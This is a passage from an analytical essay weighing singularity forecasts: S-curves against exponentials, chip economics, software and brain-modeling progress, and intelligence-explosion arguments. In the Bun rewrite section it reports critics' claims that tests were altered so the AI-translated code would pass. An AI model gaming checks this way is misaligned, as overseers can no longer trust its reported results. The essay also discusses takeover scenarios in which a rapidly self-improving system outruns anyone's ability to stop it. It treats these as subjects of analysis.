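| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After five periods the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 3%, which a small measurement error could hide. After twelve periods the exponential is five times as high. If the ceiling were 1,000,000, the S-curve would be at 32 after five periods and 1,023 after ten. A forecaster with data from the first five periods therefore cannot tell whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million, or whether there is one at all.

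Modis thought most people would notice the difference once it reached 15%. By then the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, so it can still grow roughly sevenfold. In the example, this happens soon after the seventh period.

He combined this with the claim that a process cannot seriously affect society before it has achieved a tenth of its final growth, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the full-grown tree's height may still be eaten by rabbits. It follows that anything already transforming society can grow at most about tenfold. In his three examples (American oil, transistors on a chip and world population), the largest remaining increase was 14-fold, which he thought too small to be alarming.

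This is the weakest step in his case. A tree's final height and its ability to survive rabbits both depend on the kind of tree, but there is no similar reason for computers to start mattering to people only when they are within a factor of ten of their limit.

His record with S-curves is mixed. He fitted one to AIDS deaths up to 1988 and expected them to level off at about 2.3% of all deaths in the United States, and by 1995 they more or less had. His ceiling of 72% for American internet users was less accurate, and Fisher and Severini used it against him. As for oil, fracking has since raised annual American production to new records. The logistic law is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but the height of the ceiling has to be estimated by other means.

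### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil has always accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve. He counts five ways of building computers so far, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes further without losing the vacuum, they turned to transistors. Each paradigm leveled off or was about to, but another replaced it, so the price of computation kept falling. In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

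In a reply published with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Ray Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a thesis Kurzweil did not hold. His thesis was about information technologies, he said, which do not include car accidents, AIDS or nuclear power. He added that the number of internet users does not measure computing either, since the number of people doing anything is bound to level off. He said the right measure is calculations per second per constant dollar, which had been rising for well over a century.

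In *There will be no singularity extended* (2011), Modis agreed that a new S-curve can begin where an old one ends, but he expected slow growth in between. He also argued that a series of S-curves usually fits inside a larger one. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and the whole series leveled off because there were only so many to find.

Kurzweil also accepts a limit, based on the matter and energy that computation requires, but in his reply he put it trillions of times above the level at the time. A trillionfold increase is about 40 doublings. He and Modis therefore disagree about how high the final limit is, and data from far below it can't settle that.

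Kurzweil's reply assumes that another way of building computers exists, that engineers will find it in time, and that someone will pay for it. Four successful replacements are encouraging, but that is a small number to base a law on. Growth in other technologies has sometimes stopped and sometimes sped up. *Review of Kurzweil the singularity is near*, a page on the forum LessWrong, mentions that top speeds in aerospace rose exponentially until people reached space and then stopped rising, while the growth rate of DNA sequencing suddenly increased several times over.

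The assumption about payment is easy to underestimate. Fisher and Severini cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, an industry must double its research effort every 13 years to keep up the same rate of progress. The chip industry has done this so far, but the number of people who could become engineers is limited, so the doubling can't continue forever unless machines take over the research, as Good expected.

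### What has happened to chips and their prices

Moore's law brought prices down because each new generation of chips fitted more transistors onto a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, without costing proportionately more. But wafer prices have since risen steeply. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports that a wafer cost less than $5,000 ten years earlier. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, now charges about $18,000 to $20,000 for a wafer in the generation called 3 nanometers and about $30,000 in the next, and is reportedly considering $45,000 for the one after that. Gains in density have also shrunk. If a wafer costs 50% more and holds 20% more transistors, each transistor costs 25% more.

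Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate* reports Google figures showing that the cost of a transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometer generation and has been flat since. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, mentions an analysis that likewise found no decrease in transistor cost in over a decade. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that the cost per transistor has begun to rise, although transistors are still shrinking. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* concludes that the part of Moore's law that has ended is "using scaling to drive cost." Kurzweil and Modis had both expected the law to end around this time.

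The price of computation has still kept falling. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, calculates that the performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance on paper, so it gives about 37 times as much per dollar. That is already well above the factor of 14 that Modis considered the most we could expect.

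This supports Kurzweil's choice of measure. He preferred the price of computation to the number of transistors because the price also reflects clever design. Designers have found ways to get more out of transistors that no longer get cheaper, such as building chips for the particular arithmetic that neural networks need. However, these chips are still integrated circuits, so the sixth paradigm has not replaced the fifth, and a gain from specializing may be hard to repeat.

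Epoch AI's figures give much less support to the claim that doubling times keep shrinking. If performance per dollar had doubled every year, it would have grown about 500-fold between 2016 and 2025. It actually grew 37-fold. The comparison is rough because Kurzweil measured computers in general and Epoch AI measures AI chips, but the difference is large.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months or so. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second, a measure that counts an operation on a 16-bit number as 16. Even if each bit-operation counts as a full computation, which is generous, 10²⁶ is still 36 doublings away. At 1.7 years per doubling, reaching it would take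 until about 2087. The exponential trend is real, but it would have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's date. We can't infer from this when machines will match people, because they may need far less hardware than that.

A shorter series of measurements can make progress look slower or faster than the long-term trend. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Someone who stopped measuring in mid-2024 might have concluded that the trend had ended, or, if they had started then, that Kurzweil's yearly doubling had arrived.

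Spending has grown faster than value for money. The purchases that Epoch AI tracks rose roughly sixteenfold, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Modis had predicted that people would stop wanting more computing power, as they had stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators, and so far he has been wrong. But spending cannot grow indefinitely. Another sixteenfold increase would bring it to nearly $4 trillion a year, and one more would bring it to about half of world output.

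### Why an exponential never reaches infinity

An exponential has a finite value at every date, as Walsh pointed out, and Kurzweil himself says that growth rates "remain finite". Its doubling time is fixed, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. On a hyperbola such as 1/(1 − t), however, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

Chalmers discusses a forecast of this second shape, which he calls the speed explosion. Yudkowsky gave a short version of it in 1996. Suppose that machines as good as human engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. The machines run on those computers, so they do the next two years of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

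2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

Each step covers half of the time remaining before the end of the fourth year, so the total approaches four years but never exceeds it. After ten doublings, 3.996 years have passed and the computers are 1,024 times as fast. At the end of each step, their speed is 4/(4 − t) times the original, where t is the number of years elapsed. This formula is undefined at t = 4. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent, intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

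He doesn't think this could happen, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. Manufacturing time would become an obstacle much sooner. If a factory needed three months to make each new generation of chips, however fast the designers thought, forty doublings would take about 14 years instead of slightly less than four. After the first few doublings, growth would be nearly exponential again, with one doubling every three months, which is still extremely fast. Yudkowsky later marked his essay as obsolete.

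In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to almost two thousand years of human population growth. Their curve implied that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Growth slowed long before then, which Modis attributes mainly to richer people finding things they would rather do than have children. The curve failed to predict this slowdown even though it had fitted centuries of earlier data well.

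In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess uses the same kind of growth to make Kurzweil's forecast look ridiculous. He calculates that if doubling times keep shrinking, then after 15 cycles and about 27 years, all the technological change of the twentieth century would happen in about eight hours. He attributes this to the nature of exponential trends, but exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every decade, as Kurzweil says, it would be about six and a half times as high after 27 years. However, Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which invites Bess's objection. Bess's result is a good reason to think that such growth must break down at some point, but it doesn't show how far the growth would go first.

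### Three readings of the word

The confusion between exponentials and hyperbolas is one source of a trilemma for Singularitarians, an argument that leaves them three options and finds something wrong with each:

- If they mean a singularity literally, it is a mathematical artifact. A simple formula for water circling a drain gives its speed as c/r, where c is a constant and r is the distance from the center. At the center, r is zero and the speed is infinite. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the formula is wrong there.
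- If they mean it as a metaphor for a radical change that accelerating technology will bring, the data do not settle whether it is coming, because an S-curve fits them as well as an exponential does.
- If they mean neither, the word is meaningless. So are the claims that the Singularity will happen soon and that people should act to make it go well.

The conclusion is that everyone should stop using the word "singularity". Someone can accept the trilemma and still expect machines to surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky still expected this when he gave up the word.

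Chalmers rejects a literal reading of "singularity" but keeps the idea. He says that if speed and intelligence went far beyond human capacity in a short time, the process would be "similar enough" to a mathematical singularity to justify the name. "Far beyond human capacity" is vague, as "tall" is, but it still has meaning. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence through successive generations of intelligent systems, which does not require anything to become infinite.

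A defender of the trilemma can answer that Chalmers has chosen the metaphor and now faces the problem with the data. That is true, but the problem is smaller for him because he relies on Good's argument about machines that design machines, and expressly declines to set dates by extending hardware trends. He also doesn't need growth to continue forever. Suppose human-level ability is 100 on the scale in the table above. Both the exponential and the S-curve pass 100 during the seventh period, and a person living through it could hardly tell which curve they were on. If human level were 2,000, only the exponential would reach it.

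Vinge made the same point in his reply to Modis, saying that the critical question was how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. Everything Vinge predicted and feared would still happen if progress followed an S-curve with a high enough ceiling.

Finite growth has changed the world before. Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, recalls that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve looked the same, with three doublings each time, but the consequences were far greater. The curve did not show when ordinary people would begin to care. To predict the equivalent point for machine intelligence, we would need to know how much computation it takes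 to match a person and how good the software has to be, and a graph of chip prices shows neither.

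## Whether faster computers bring better software and a working model of the brain

Lanier thought that software would hold computers back no matter how much hardware improved. In 2000 he accepted that computer speed for the same price was doubling about every year and a half, and that a machine a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he rejected the fifth of the six beliefs he listed, that better hardware brings better software. He called the lack of progress in software the "Great Shame" of computer science.

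### Why Lanier expected software to lag

Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search their contents. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. On the far more powerful laptop he owned in 2000, he had to let it run overnight.

Faster computers don't always finish jobs sooner, partly because the work can grow faster than the amount of data. Suppose a program compares every file with every other file. With 1,000 files there are about 500,000 pairs, and with 2,000 files there are about 2 million, so twice the files means four times the work. If the next computer is twice as fast but holds twice as many files, the job takes twice as long. In some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

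The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, so a fast processor spent much of its time waiting for data.

Lanier's other main reason was what he called brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." A single wrong character can stop a program from starting. As programs grow, they contain more old code that is hard to replace because other code depends on it. Programmers rushing to release the next version seldom have time to make their successors' work easier. Lanier saw no evidence that computers were improving fast enough under Moore's law to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

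Lanier therefore doubted that anyone could write the first program capable of designing its successors. Humans, he wrote, had "given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". Some of his colleagues imagined that a neural net might instead grow so large and fast that it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier answered that in every known case, things that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs adapt quickly to new drugs, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He predicted a "planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone would work to keep the computers running.

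He admitted that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. He also left open whether software is inherently unwieldy or is unwieldy because people make mistakes. He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts of the Singularity had any credibility.

### Kurzweil's numbers

Kurzweil replied that anyone who missed the old software should try using it. He pointed out that software for landing airplanes hardly ever failed. In 1985, a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 one with a vocabulary of 100,000 words cost $50. He thought computers felt slow mainly because users kept giving them more to do.

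He agreed that software was improving more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power that a dollar bought doubled every year. At those rates, over 24 years, productivity would grow 16-fold and processing power per dollar nearly 17 million-fold.

His evidence for the slower rate was that three or four of his employees could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. Four people working for three months is 12 person-months, and a dozen people working for a year is 144. A twelvefold gain in 25 years means a doubling about every seven years, which is close to his estimate. But this is his recollection of his own teams, and it measures how fast people write programs they already know how to write. Gains in that speed would not help someone who has no idea how to write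 an intelligent program.

Kurzweil's answer was to copy the brain. The engineer Lloyd Watts had already built software models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound, which helped a speech recognition system pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil called it "conservative" to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by 2031. Five years later, at MIT, he shortened this to 20 years, which moved the predicted date to November 2026.

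Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which means being so absorbed in today's difficulties that one underestimates long-term progress. In 1985, he said, biochemists who had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. At a constant pace they would have needed 10,000 years, but if the pace doubled every year they would need fewer than 14. The example illustrates exponential growth well, but the biochemists knew roughly how long the genome was, whereas nobody knew how much was left to learn about the brain.

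### What the size of a genome shows about a brain

Kurzweil argued that the brain's design was fairly simple. The human genome, a person's full set of DNA, has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. With four possible letters, each pair takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded to 800 million. Much of this is repetition, and in 2001 he estimated that removing it would leave only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word.

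He estimated that a list of the brain's 100 trillion connections would contain a million times more information than that, so the genome cannot contain the list. It must instead specify processes that start with partly random wiring and organize it with the help of experience. Kurzweil concluded that engineers would not need trillions of lines of code to build something comparable.

By 2010 Ray Kurzweil estimated the genome's information at 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, or about a million lines of code by his count. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

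P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, thought this was nonsense. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he replied, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." The program, in his view, is the development of the organism, during which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a small protein that plays a role in the brain. Its effects depend on several other proteins. Biologists discovered these effects by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the rest, and could not have deduced them from the genetic sequence.

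Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed reconstructing the brain from the genome, and that he expected scientists to understand its basic principles within two decades, not the one decade Myers had reported. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out that the two men therefore agreed that scientists have to study the brain itself. They still disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain can be. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and announces that this is all the information needed to create every program that runs on it.

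The comparison is a little unfair, because people write those programs separately, while an embryo does build a brain from its genome. But the embryo starts from an egg cell and grows in a womb, and Kurzweil's 25 million bytes leave out both. A bread recipe likewise fits on one page because it doesn't describe the oven or the chemistry of yeast. Someone simulating the baking on a computer would have to work those out too.

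A short design can also be hard to find. There are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 25 million bytes. Kurzweil's argument shows at best that one of them would work, not how long people will take to find it. Myers objected that Kurzweil had no way of measuring how much scientists knew, how much they needed to know, or how quickly they were learning it. He said that he did not mind which date Kurzweil chose, and asked, "Why not say 5 years? Why not 50?"

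### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves introduced the "complexity brake" as a reason to expect progress to slow, in their MIT Technology Review article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces a passage in which they say that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

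AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software, which are to understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. They said that even a perfect scan of the brain would not make duplication possible. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relates their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

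AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves offered no measurements. Even if progress is slow and the goal is far away, it doesn't follow that nobody will reach it by 2045. Myers had made essentially the same objection to Kurzweil, whose forecast had no baseline.

The brake is not a law of nature either. A reader of Kling's blog remarked that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody had known about. Both have a point, since Newton made it much easier to predict a planet's position, but physics has still become harder to master.

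Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and cited only an essay from 2001. Allen and Greaves had also written that evolution and the environment had refined every neural circuit individually. Kurzweil replied that the genome is much too small to describe so many circuits one by one. That is a good objection to the claim about evolution, but the environment can shape a circuit without the genome having to describe it.

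Kurzweil could also point to evidence that software had improved faster than Lanier noticed. A 2010 report by the US president's science advisers described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is only one kind of problem, and probably a favorable one, but it shows that software can improve faster than hardware.

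Replying to Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking mainly of brain scans.

### Networks that learned without a theory of the brain

Cannon was right that people could do without the understanding, but they turned out not to need the scans either. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) explained that computers had been too slow to make solid ideas about neural networks from the 1990s feasible. Graphics chips removed that limit, and rapid progress followed. Developers then trained the much larger networks that now write programs and prove theorems, without having to reverse-engineer a brain.

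Allen and Greaves wrote, in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, that people could not create the software that might start a Singularity without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". People still dispute whether today's software could start one, but it has acquired a very wide range of intellectual abilities without its developers having that understanding. Engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts the billions of numbers in a network until it predicts text well. They then have to study the network to find out how it works, as researchers did when they found the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

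The same thing happened with protein folding. In 2010 biologists could not yet work out a protein's shape from its sequence, which Myers listed as a first step they still had to take. By the end of 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from known examples and did not simulate how a protein folds. Myers was still right in his formal prediction that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of everything the protein does.

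Kurzweil was mostly wrong about where the software would come from. But he also said that copying the brain was not the only route, and he recommended neural nets and other self-organizing methods as a way to make software more complex without making it more brittle. The general form of his genome argument also looks better now, since a short program and a great deal of experience did produce something far more complicated than the program. However, engineers did not find that program in the genome, and it needs far more words than any child hears.

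Lanier was wrong to treat the ever larger neural net as a fantasy. Hardware made it possible, as the fifth belief implies. But he was wise to make an exception for unforeseen intellectual achievements, because at least one was needed. That was the transformer, a 2017 network design that nearly all large language models are based on. He was half right about brittleness. A language model will answer a misspelled question that would stop an ordinary program, but it can fail on an easy question for no obvious reason.

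### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

A project in May 2026 directly tested Lanier's argument about old code. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand. He was tired of the resulting crashes, so he had Anthropic's Claude translate it into Rust, a language designed to catch many memory errors before a program runs.

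Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that rewriting the Bun JavaScript runtime took 11 days, cost $165,000, and turned 535,000 lines of Zig into 780,000 lines of Rust. The cost works out to about 31 cents per line of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a reason to present the result favorably.

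The Bun project translated code much faster than Kurzweil's trend would suggest. Productivity that doubles every six years rises about 18-fold between 2001 and 2026. If a programmer could translate 500 lines a day in 2001, the trend would give 9,000 a day in 2026, but the Bun project averaged almost 49,000. In a comment quoted by Simon Willison (2026), the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto said that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly don't, because Bun's developers could probably move it to any language in a week or two.

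Translation is an easy case, though, because the old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a large set of tests. OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* says that the new version passed those tests on every platform and ran at least as fast as the old one. The Rust version kept the old architecture and contained many blocks marked "unsafe", in which Rust does not enforce all its rules about memory. According to Root.cz, the developers stayed close to the original to make the translation easy to check. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* said that some tests had been changed to let the Rust version pass, and that users were reporting bugs the Zig version never had.

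Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blames Bun's earlier troubles on its developers. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that Sumner moved fast and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If Kelley is right, human error made Bun unwieldy, which is the more hopeful answer to the question Lanier left open.

The evidence from the following months is mixed. By 19 July, Willison had found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on what appeared to be millions of devices. Claude had rewritten part of the software that Claude Code runs on. This is a little like what Lanier's colleagues imagined, although Sumner directed the work and nobody reported a moment of insight.

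But the project still had no stable public release. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found that the number of changes proposed by the project's AI agent and still awaiting a decision rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July. According to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, by mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open proposals from all sources and had missed several announced release dates. Sumner said that most proposals now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

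Many of these open proposals may have been improvements rather than bugs, but someone still has to decide what to do with each one. Lanier expected maintenance work to grow along with the software, and at Bun it did, but he did not expect machines to create and do so much of it.

### How much of the brain anyone has modeled

Progress on the brain has been much slower. A reader answered Myers in 2010 by citing Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who thought the whole human brain could be simulated within ten years. From 2013 to 2023, the European Union funded the Human Brain Project, which Markram had proposed. It produced brain maps and useful computing tools, but no working simulation of a human brain.

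In October 2024 an international team published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A simple simulation based on the fly's wiring correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, so a diagram can be informative. But biologists have had a nearly complete diagram for a tiny worm with only 302 neurons since 1986, and decades later they still could not predict most of its behavior from the wiring. Allen and Greaves made the same point with their comparison to birds.

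Kurzweil's forecast for November 2026 has therefore failed, if a model of a brain region means a detailed working account of what the region does. Skepticblog complained in 2010 that his forecasts about the brain were so vague that he could claim success at any time. He could do so now by counting every rough set of equations as a model, but he wanted the models to supply the software for human-level intelligence, and rough equations could not have done that. In 2001 he set a deadline of 2031 for detailed models, which has not passed yet.

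The failure does little to weaken Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines, which no longer depends on copying the brain, but it matters much more for people who hope to be uploaded. Myers accepted that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats similar elements, but he said that each of its neurons is as unique as a snowflake and that the differences matter. He added that an array of identical modules would certainly not reproduce Kurzweil's brain. A language model trained on everything Kurzweil has written might imitate him very well, but an upload would have to copy the connections between his neurons, which his writings do not record.

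## Whether machines that improve themselves would set off an intelligence explosion

When Claude translated Bun into Rust, it improved software that Claude Code depends on, but this did not make Claude better at programming. An intelligence explosion requires improvements that make a machine better at finding further improvements. If this feedback were strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even if chips stopped getting cheaper and nobody ever understood the brain.

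### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for the explosion comes down to two steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

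The first step is true by definition, since designing machines is intellectual work. The second step needs more support, because a machine could design better than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by supposing that the machine is the best that people could build. Since it designs better than they do, it can build something better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But each machine might be only slightly better than the last, and such a sequence can level off, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never gets past 2.

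Chalmers's own argument is more careful about this:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also applies only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops machines or people from using their abilities. Chalmers considers lack of motivation and active prevention the most likely reasons the explosion would not happen.

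He supports the first premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve on a method that works. Human reproduction is an exception, because it produces human-level intelligence but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex. People can improve a learning program, though, by giving it more data or a better algorithm.

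The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers said the thesis was perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument, and was later mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper concentrated on it.

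### How fast the loop would run

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a formula for the speed of the process:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort put into making a system more intelligent, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The speed of improvement depends on both. If recalcitrance rises as the system improves, progress slows unless optimization power rises fast enough to make up for it.

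At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the machine becomes more capable, it supplies more of the effort itself. A simple way to write this is

dI/dt = I^r

where I is the machine's intelligence, which starts at 1, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The exponent r describes how strongly intelligence feeds back into progress. If effort grows as I^a and resistance as I^b, then r = a − b. The equation has these results:

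| r | I at time 1 | I at time 2 | I at time 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 | 18 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | – | 1.8 |

With r = 0.5, I equals (1 + t/2)², and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 1.5, I equals 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at time 2.

Bostrom assumes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence while resistance falls in inverse proportion to it, which makes r equal to 2 once the machine does nearly all the work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) writes that intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom doesn't expect literal infinity, but he thinks the step to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years.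 If so, one project might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

Proponents and skeptics therefore disagree largely about the value of r, and also about how long it would hold, since nothing in nature follows such a curve forever. If r were 1.5 at first and then fell to 0.5, the explosion would end, but the machine might by then be 100 times as intelligent as at the start. An r below 1 does not rule out superintelligence either. In the table, a machine with r = 0.5 still reaches 100 times its starting intelligence, which takes 18 years if one unit of time is a year.

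The value of r also depends on how one measures intelligence. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers likewise admits that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. He asks only for a scale that fits reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, doubts that such a scale exists. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, he says that the fear of a takeover by superhuman AI rests on five assumptions without evidence:

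1. AI is already becoming more intelligent than people, at an exponential rate.
2. AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
3. People can make human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. Superintelligence can solve most of our problems.

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence consists of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is less capable in other ways. Kelly expects many kinds of artificial minds, each better than ours at some things and worse at others.

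Kelly is right that many minds cannot be ranked, but some can. It may be pointless to ask whether a surgeon or a composer is more intelligent, yet both are better than a toddler at nearly every intellectual task. A machine that was better than people at nearly every such task would be more intelligent by any sensible standard. Good's loop could run even if the machine were skilled only at designing AI. His objection is then a reason to doubt that the resulting machine would also excel at diplomacy or surgery.

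François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, raised a similar objection. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky replied that we do not face all possible problems, because the world has patterns.

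He gave the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one particular coin. An old rule by the mathematician Laplace learns from experience instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. It works for coins with any bias, so it is more general than the fixed guess, but it never detects the pattern if heads and tails alternate. A person would, and is therefore more general still. Similarly, people can survive on the Moon and octopuses cannot, even though evolution prepared neither for it. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it leaves open how far beyond human generality a machine could go.

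Kelly's first complaint was that money and computing power were growing exponentially but performance was not. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil conceded in a written reply that AI improves by levels and that each new level takes exponentially more computation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions a better measure of performance that has since appeared, a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long skilled people need for them. In 2025 METR reported that the length of software task an agent could finish with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. So at least one measure of performance has grown exponentially. However, developers were also spending far more every year, so this growth need not have come from machines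 improving machines.

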